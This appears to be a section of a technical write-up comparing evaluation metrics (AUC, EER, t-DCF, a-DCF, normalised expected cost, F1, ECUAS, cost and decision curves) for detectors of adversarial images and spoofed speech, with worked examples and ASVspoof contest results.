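This example compares two hypothetical detectors, X and Y, and ignores misclassified images. Each detector has one useful threshold, and its ROC curve consists of two straight lines, one from the "accept everything" corner to the point for that threshold and one from there to the "flag everything" corner. Of 10,000 images, 100 are adversarial, and missing one counts as much as 16.5 false alarms.

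| | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 10% |
| Forgeries caught | 60% | 90% |
| AUC | 0.795 | 0.900 |
| Area under the curve up to 10% false alarms | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| False alarms | 99 | 990 |
| Missed forgeries | 40 | 10 |
| Total cost, in false alarms | 759 | 1,155 |

Y has a much higher AUC, but its expected cost is about 50% higher. The AUC advantage comes entirely from false-alarm rates above 10%, where neither detector would be worth running at these stakes.

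The equal error rate (EER), another common measure, has the same weakness. It is the error rate at the threshold where the detector's miss rate equals its false-alarm rate. Y's EER is 10% and X's is about 29%, so Y again looks far better, although the operator has no reason to want the two rates equal. In *ASVspoof 2021*, the evaluation plan for a contest on detecting faked speech, Delgado, Evans and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that international standards for biometric testing deprecate the EER.

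### The cost function of speaker verification

Many speaker-verification systems combine a verifier, which compares the caller's voice with a stored recording, and a countermeasure, which checks for faked speech. The system accepts a caller only if both parts do.

Researchers call the three groups of test recordings target trials (the right person), nontarget trials (another person who is not trying to deceive) and spoofed trials (a synthetic, converted or replayed voice). These correspond to correct, misclassified and forged images. The names of the errors are reversed, though, because in this field a "miss" means rejecting a target and a "false alarm" means accepting anyone else.

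Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *t-DCF*, proposed the tandem detection cost function to rate the two parts together. A revised version appeared in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*. Written with acceptance rates, it is

$$\text{t-DCF}=C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi_{\text{tar}}\,(1-u_g v_t)+C_{\text{fa}}\,\pi_{\text{non}}\,u_g v_n+C_{\text{spoof}}\,\pi_{\text{spoof}}\,u_s v_s$$

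The countermeasure passes a fraction $u_g$ of genuine speech and $u_s$ of spoofed speech. The verifier passes fractions $v_t$, $v_n$ and $v_s$ of the target, nontarget and spoofed trials. Multiplying these rates assumes that the countermeasure and verifier make errors independently. The paper's main justification for this assumption is practical, because it lets different teams measure the two systems on different data.

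The three errors that carry a cost are rejecting a target, accepting a nontarget and accepting a spoofed trial. A correct decision has a cost of 0 whichever component makes it, so there is no cost when the verifier rejects a spoofed trial that the countermeasure accepted.

The three priors are the shares of each type of trial expected in the application. In the ASVspoof 2019 test data for synthetic and converted speech, 62% of the trials were spoofed and 5% were targets, while the cost function assumed 5% spoofed and about 94% targets. Kinnunen and colleagues point out that nobody can measure the real share of attacks, since a bank can't count the ones it fails to detect. An evaluator therefore has to choose a reasonable value before seeing any results.

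The 2018 version had four costs, two for the verifier and two for the countermeasure. A bank could set different costs for a customer locked out by the verifier and one locked out by the countermeasure, although both suffer the same inconvenience. The 2020 version assigns costs to the whole system's decisions, so rejecting a target has only one cost. With the costs of 1 and 10 that both papers use, the two versions give the same total. The change matters when the two lockout costs differ, because the 2018 version then penalises one part's mistakes more than the other's.

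### Where the parallel with images fails

A verifier can stop a fake that the countermeasure misses, but no later check can stop a forgery that an image detector misses, because a forgery is by definition an image that has fooled the classifier. Spoofed trials are closer to all attacked images, including those that fail to fool the classifier, with $v_s$ as the attack's success rate.

The t-DCF also uses the same rate $u_g$ for targets and nontargets, because both are genuine speech and a countermeasure can barely tell them apart. An image detector may flag misclassified images much more often than correctly classified ones, so scoring it requires separate rates $a_c$ and $a_m$.

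Finally, a contest organiser can fix the nontarget share for all entrants, because whether a trial is a nontarget depends only on who is speaking. The share of misclassified images, however, changes with the classifier.

Shim and colleagues' architecture-agnostic version, the a-DCF, is a closer match because it needs only one score and one threshold. If its three costs are set to the stakes, it equals $E$, as defined at the start of this section, divided by the cost of the better trivial rule.

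### The values that contests use

The ASVspoof contests of 2019 and 2021 assumed that 94.05% of trials were targets, 0.95% nontargets and 5% spoofed. Rejecting a target cost 1, and accepting either kind of impostor cost 10. The latest edition, described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), keeps these values and uses the a-DCF to rank complete verification systems. For countermeasures on their own, it uses a two-group version with 95% genuine speech, 5% spoofed speech and the same costs. *QBFF* (2026), which describes a new countermeasure, still uses the two-group values.

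Kinnunen and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate a hypothetical bank and said they were not based on real banking data. Sharing the values makes different teams' results comparable, but the factor of 10 isn't evidence of what a successful attack costs an operator. The equal costs for nontargets and spoofed trials are also a choice. Shim and colleagues use them on the principle that errors count the same whatever their cause, though they note that a fraudster may do more harm than an accidental impostor.

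The assumed share of attacks also affects how much a better detector can help. On the 2015 contest data, Kinnunen and colleagues compared a verifier with no countermeasure to the same verifier with a perfect one. If 5% of trials are spoofed, the perfect countermeasure cuts the t-DCF by 61%, from 0.4061 to 0.1601. If 0.1% are spoofed, it cuts it by only 3%, from 0.1709 to 0.1660, and the best real countermeasure reaches 0.1661.

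### A score of 1 for a useless system

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, argues that expected cost should replace most of the usual measures of classification. The general formula allows any number of classes and decisions:

$$EC=\sum_i\sum_j c_{ij}\,P_i\,R_{ij}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the cost of decision $j$ when the true class is $i$, $P_i$ is the share of inputs in class $i$, and $R_{ij}$ is the fraction of class $i$ that receives decision $j$. Accuracy is the special case in which every error costs 1 and the shares come from the test set.

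Ferrer normalises this cost by dividing it by the cost of the best rule that ignores the input, so a system that scores above 1 is useless. In the running example, accepting everything costs 3,600 and flagging everything costs 10,800, so the divisor is 3,600. The looser threshold scores 2,106/3,600, or 0.585, and the stricter one scores 0.603.

The choice of baseline affects the ratio but not the ranking. Suppose the operator assigns a cost of 0.2 to each justified flag, as in the consistent table, and costs of 2 and 20 to the two kinds of accepted error. Every total then rises by 200, and the looser threshold scores 0.607 instead of 0.585. Setting the cost of every correct decision to zero removes this ambiguity.

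A similar constant appears in the contests where the organisers supplied a fixed verifier, whose errors set a floor that even a perfect countermeasure can't get below. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), the summary of the later contest, reports that the 2019 metric left out this floor and the 2021 metric included it. On the 2019 data, the two best countermeasures against synthetic speech had costs of 0.0692 and 0.1104, including a floor of 0.0627. The second cost is 1.6 times the first with the floor included and 7.3 times the first with it subtracted.

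### The case against F-scores

The F1 score combines precision (the fraction of flagged inputs that are attacks) with recall (the fraction of attacks that the detector flags). Ferrer shows that F1 can give different scores to systems with identical costs. The first three rows below restate one of Ferrer's examples for a detector that receives 1,000 inputs, 100 of them attacks, where a missed attack and a false alarm have equal costs.

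| Missed attacks | False alarms | Normalised cost | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 45 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0 (flags everything) | 900 | 9.00 | 0.18 |

All three detectors make 90 mistakes, but F1 is higher for those that flag more inputs. The last row shows that a detector that flags everything and makes 900 mistakes can get the same F1 as one that makes 90.

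Someone who prefers F1 because missed attacks are worse than false alarms can instead enter that preference as a cost, as Ferrer suggests. If each missed attack counts double, the three detectors score 0.45, 0.68 and 0.90, the same order as under F1. The operator can see and change the weight, and flagging everything still scores far worse, at 4.5.

### Poor scores or a poor threshold

A detector can have a high expected cost because its scores don't separate adversarial inputs from clean ones, or because its threshold is badly set. The threshold is much easier to fix, so it helps to measure the two problems separately.

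*ASVspoof 5* gives each countermeasure two costs. The minimum cost uses the best threshold for the test data, which the organisers can find only because they have the correct labels. The actual cost uses a threshold fixed in advance from the error costs and the assumed shares of genuine and spoofed speech. This threshold treats each score as a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording is if it is genuine than if it is spoofed. With the contest's values, rejecting all genuine speech costs 1.9 times as much as accepting all spoofed speech, so the system should accept a recording when its score exceeds $-\ln 1.9$, or about −0.64.

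Scores that work properly with such a fixed threshold are *calibrated*. The three leading entries in the category that allowed outside training data show how much this can matter:

| Entry | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| T45 | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| T36 | 0.094 | 1.000 |
| T27 | 0.094 | 0.138 |

T45 has the best scores in the category, but at the fixed threshold of −0.64 it accepts every recording. Wang and colleagues explain that the top systems had mapped their scores into the range from 0 to 1, so every score was above the threshold. Of the 34 entries, 14 had an actual cost of exactly 1, and T27 had the lowest. The contest encouraged log-likelihood ratios but didn't require them, and it ranked entries by minimum cost, so these results don't mean that the teams were unable to calibrate their scores.

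Recalibration changes the values of the scores but not their order. In *WeDefense* (2026), a toolkit for detecting fake audio, researchers fitted a logistic regression to the scores on the contest's development data. The actual cost of one model fell from 0.121 to 0.047 on those data and from 0.417 to 0.224 on the test data. Another model's cost fell from 0.741 to 0.283 on the development data but only from 0.887 to 0.723 on the test data, which contained different attacks.

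Choosing the threshold directly on development data runs the same risk. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* tried this with the best 2019 countermeasures. For replayed recordings, the development threshold gave a cost of 0.0718, compared with 0.0715 for the best possible threshold. For synthetic and converted speech, the costs were 0.3260 and 0.0367. The paper suggests that this gap may be larger because those attacks are more varied.

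A detector can be well calibrated and still not be useful. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) give the example of a system that always outputs the overall share of each class, which makes its probabilities perfectly calibrated but uninformative about the input. They recommend using calibration to diagnose faults during development and cost to choose between finished systems. The actual cost is the one to compare for an operator who has to run a detector as delivered, while the minimum cost is more relevant to someone who can recalibrate it on suitable data.

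With three image groups, the fixed rule is the per-image rule given earlier. A tester can compare the cost of following that rule before and after recalibrating the three probabilities.

### When nobody knows the cost of a flag

Sometimes a developer can't assign a cost to a flag because each customer will respond to it differently. Estienne and colleagues designed the ECUAS metrics for this case. The system returns an answer and an uncertainty $u$, its estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong. The version they test follows Chow's reject rule, with a cost of 1 for accepting a wrong answer and $\gamma$ for rejecting any answer. A user who trusts the estimate therefore rejects the answer when $u$ exceeds $\gamma$.

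The metrics average the resulting cost over all useful values of $\gamma$, with weights proportional to $\gamma^{\,n-1}$. With $n=1$, every value gets the same weight. If the number of possible answers is very large, so that $u$ can range from 0 to 1, the cost of one answer is then

$$u^2\ \text{ if it is right},\qquad 1+(1-u)^2\ \text{ if it is wrong}$$

With $n=0$, the corresponding costs are $u$ and $u-\ln u$. The choice of $n$ matters most for confident mistakes:

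| | Wrong answer, $u=1\%$ | Wrong answer, $u=50\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| $n=0$ | 4.62 | 1.19 |
| $n=1$ | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| $n=128$ | 1.01 | 1.01 |

A low $n$ puts most of the weight on low-cost rejections, where a user would rather reject an answer than risk a mistake if the system expressed any doubt. A very high $n$ puts nearly all the weight on rejections that cost as much as an error. Users would then accept almost everything, so the metric approaches the ordinary error rate. Estienne and colleagues recommend $n=0$ when wrong answers could have severe consequences.

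The choice of $n$ can reverse a ranking. On CIFAR-10, the large network VGG19 made fewer errors than the much smaller ResNet20 but was overconfident. After normalisation, VGG19 scored better with $n=1$ (0.127 against 0.141) and worse with $n=0$ (0.312 against 0.237). Recalibration reduced VGG19's $n=0$ score to 0.180.

For an operator worried about attacks, the main drawback of this version is that it assigns a cost of 1 to every wrong answer, whether the cause was an ordinary error or an adversarial example. The average also includes rejection costs that a particular user may never face. AUC has a similar problem, though here the weights are explicit. A user who knows the rejection cost, for instance because a reviewer charges a fixed fee per image, can use that single value instead. Estienne and colleagues add that their metrics may not suit users who set a threshold by trial and error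 and don't need meaningful probabilities.

### Plotting the result over a range of weights

People who disagree about the weights may still prefer the same detector. A *cost curve* plots each detector's expected cost, at its best threshold, across a range of weights. The table gives points on the curves for detectors X and Y, with 100 forgeries in 10,000 images. Costs are divided by the cost of the better trivial rule, either accepting everything or flagging everything, and each detector may also use either rule.

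| False alarms per missed forgery | X | Y | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie: accept everything |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | X |
| 16.5 | 0.46 | 0.70 | X |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.30 | Y |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.30 | Y |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie: flag everything |

The ranking reverses at $r=29.7$, where $99+40r=990+10r$. If experts' estimates of $r$ range from 5 to 25, they can choose X without agreeing on a value. If their estimates range from 10 to 100, they only need to decide whether a missed forgery is worse than about 30 false alarms. If only 10 images in 10,000 are forged, the ranking reverses at about $r=300$ instead.

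A *decision curve*, used in medical research, presents the same trade-off as a benefit. Its vertical axis is the net benefit:

$$NB=\frac{\text{forgeries caught}}{N}-\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\text{false alarms}}{N}$$

The horizontal axis is $p$, the probability of forgery above which the operator would want to flag an image. An expert may find it easier to state this probability than a ratio of harms. A weight of 16.5 corresponds to $p=1/17.5$, or 5.7%. At that threshold, X is worth as much as catching 54 forgeries per 10,000 images without any false alarms, and Y as much as catching 30. The curves cross at $p=3.3\%$. Ferrer prefers normalised cost because a value of 1 always indicates a useless system, and net benefit has no equivalent fixed value.

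In Shim and colleagues' results, the ranking of two real systems by normalised cost reversed when the share of spoofed trials changed. S1 was better at separating the right speakers from fakes, with an EER of 0.58% against 1.23% for S2. S2 was better at separating the right speakers from other people, with an EER of 1.27% against 1.82% for S1. S1 had the lower cost when 5% of trials were spoofed (0.0222 against 0.0268), but S2 had the lower cost when 1% were spoofed (0.0417 against 0.0578).

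Both normalised costs rose as attacks became rarer because the denominator, the cost of accepting everyone, fell from 0.6 to 0.2 per trial. Before normalisation, S1's cost fell from 0.0133 to 0.0116. Normalised costs are therefore better suited to comparing systems at the same weights and shares than to following one system across different shares.

Three image groups give a tester two ratios of stakes to vary. The tester can draw a map with one ratio on each axis and mark where each detector has the lowest expected cost, or draw a few cost curves, each with the weight of an ordinary error fixed at a different value.

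### What a report should disclose

A reader needs only a few numbers to check a comparison or redo it with other weights. For the running example at the looser threshold, they would be:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Stakes (correct, misclassified, forged) | 1.2, 1.8, 19.8 |
| Shares | 90%, 9%, 1% |
| Acceptance rates | 98%, 80%, 30% |
| Choice of threshold | Lowest expected cost on separate images, before the test |
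| Cost per 10,000 images | 2,106 |
| Cost of accepting everything | 3,600 |
| Cost of flagging everything | 10,800 |

The three acceptance rates matter most because a reader can combine them with any stakes and shares, which an AUC or a single weighted total wouldn't allow. With the published driving stakes of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, for example, the same detector has a cost of 399, compared with 490 for accepting everything. Its normalised cost is then 0.81 instead of 0.585, so the detector is still worth having, but by a smaller margin.

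Testers should also give the number of images in each group, since a rate based on 10 forgeries is very imprecise. They should report a separate acceptance rate for each attack, because when most attacks are weak, the average rate can be low even if one attack nearly always succeeds. *ASVspoof 2019* (2021) reports, for selected cases, the cost under the most damaging attack as well as the cost with all attacks pooled.

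With the rates at one threshold, readers can check whether a detector beats the trivial rules under their own weights, but they can't tell which threshold to use. To let them choose one, the report has to give the three rates at every threshold. For the 100 settings of the published six-weight scheme, this would take 300 numbers per attack, which would fit in a supplementary file.
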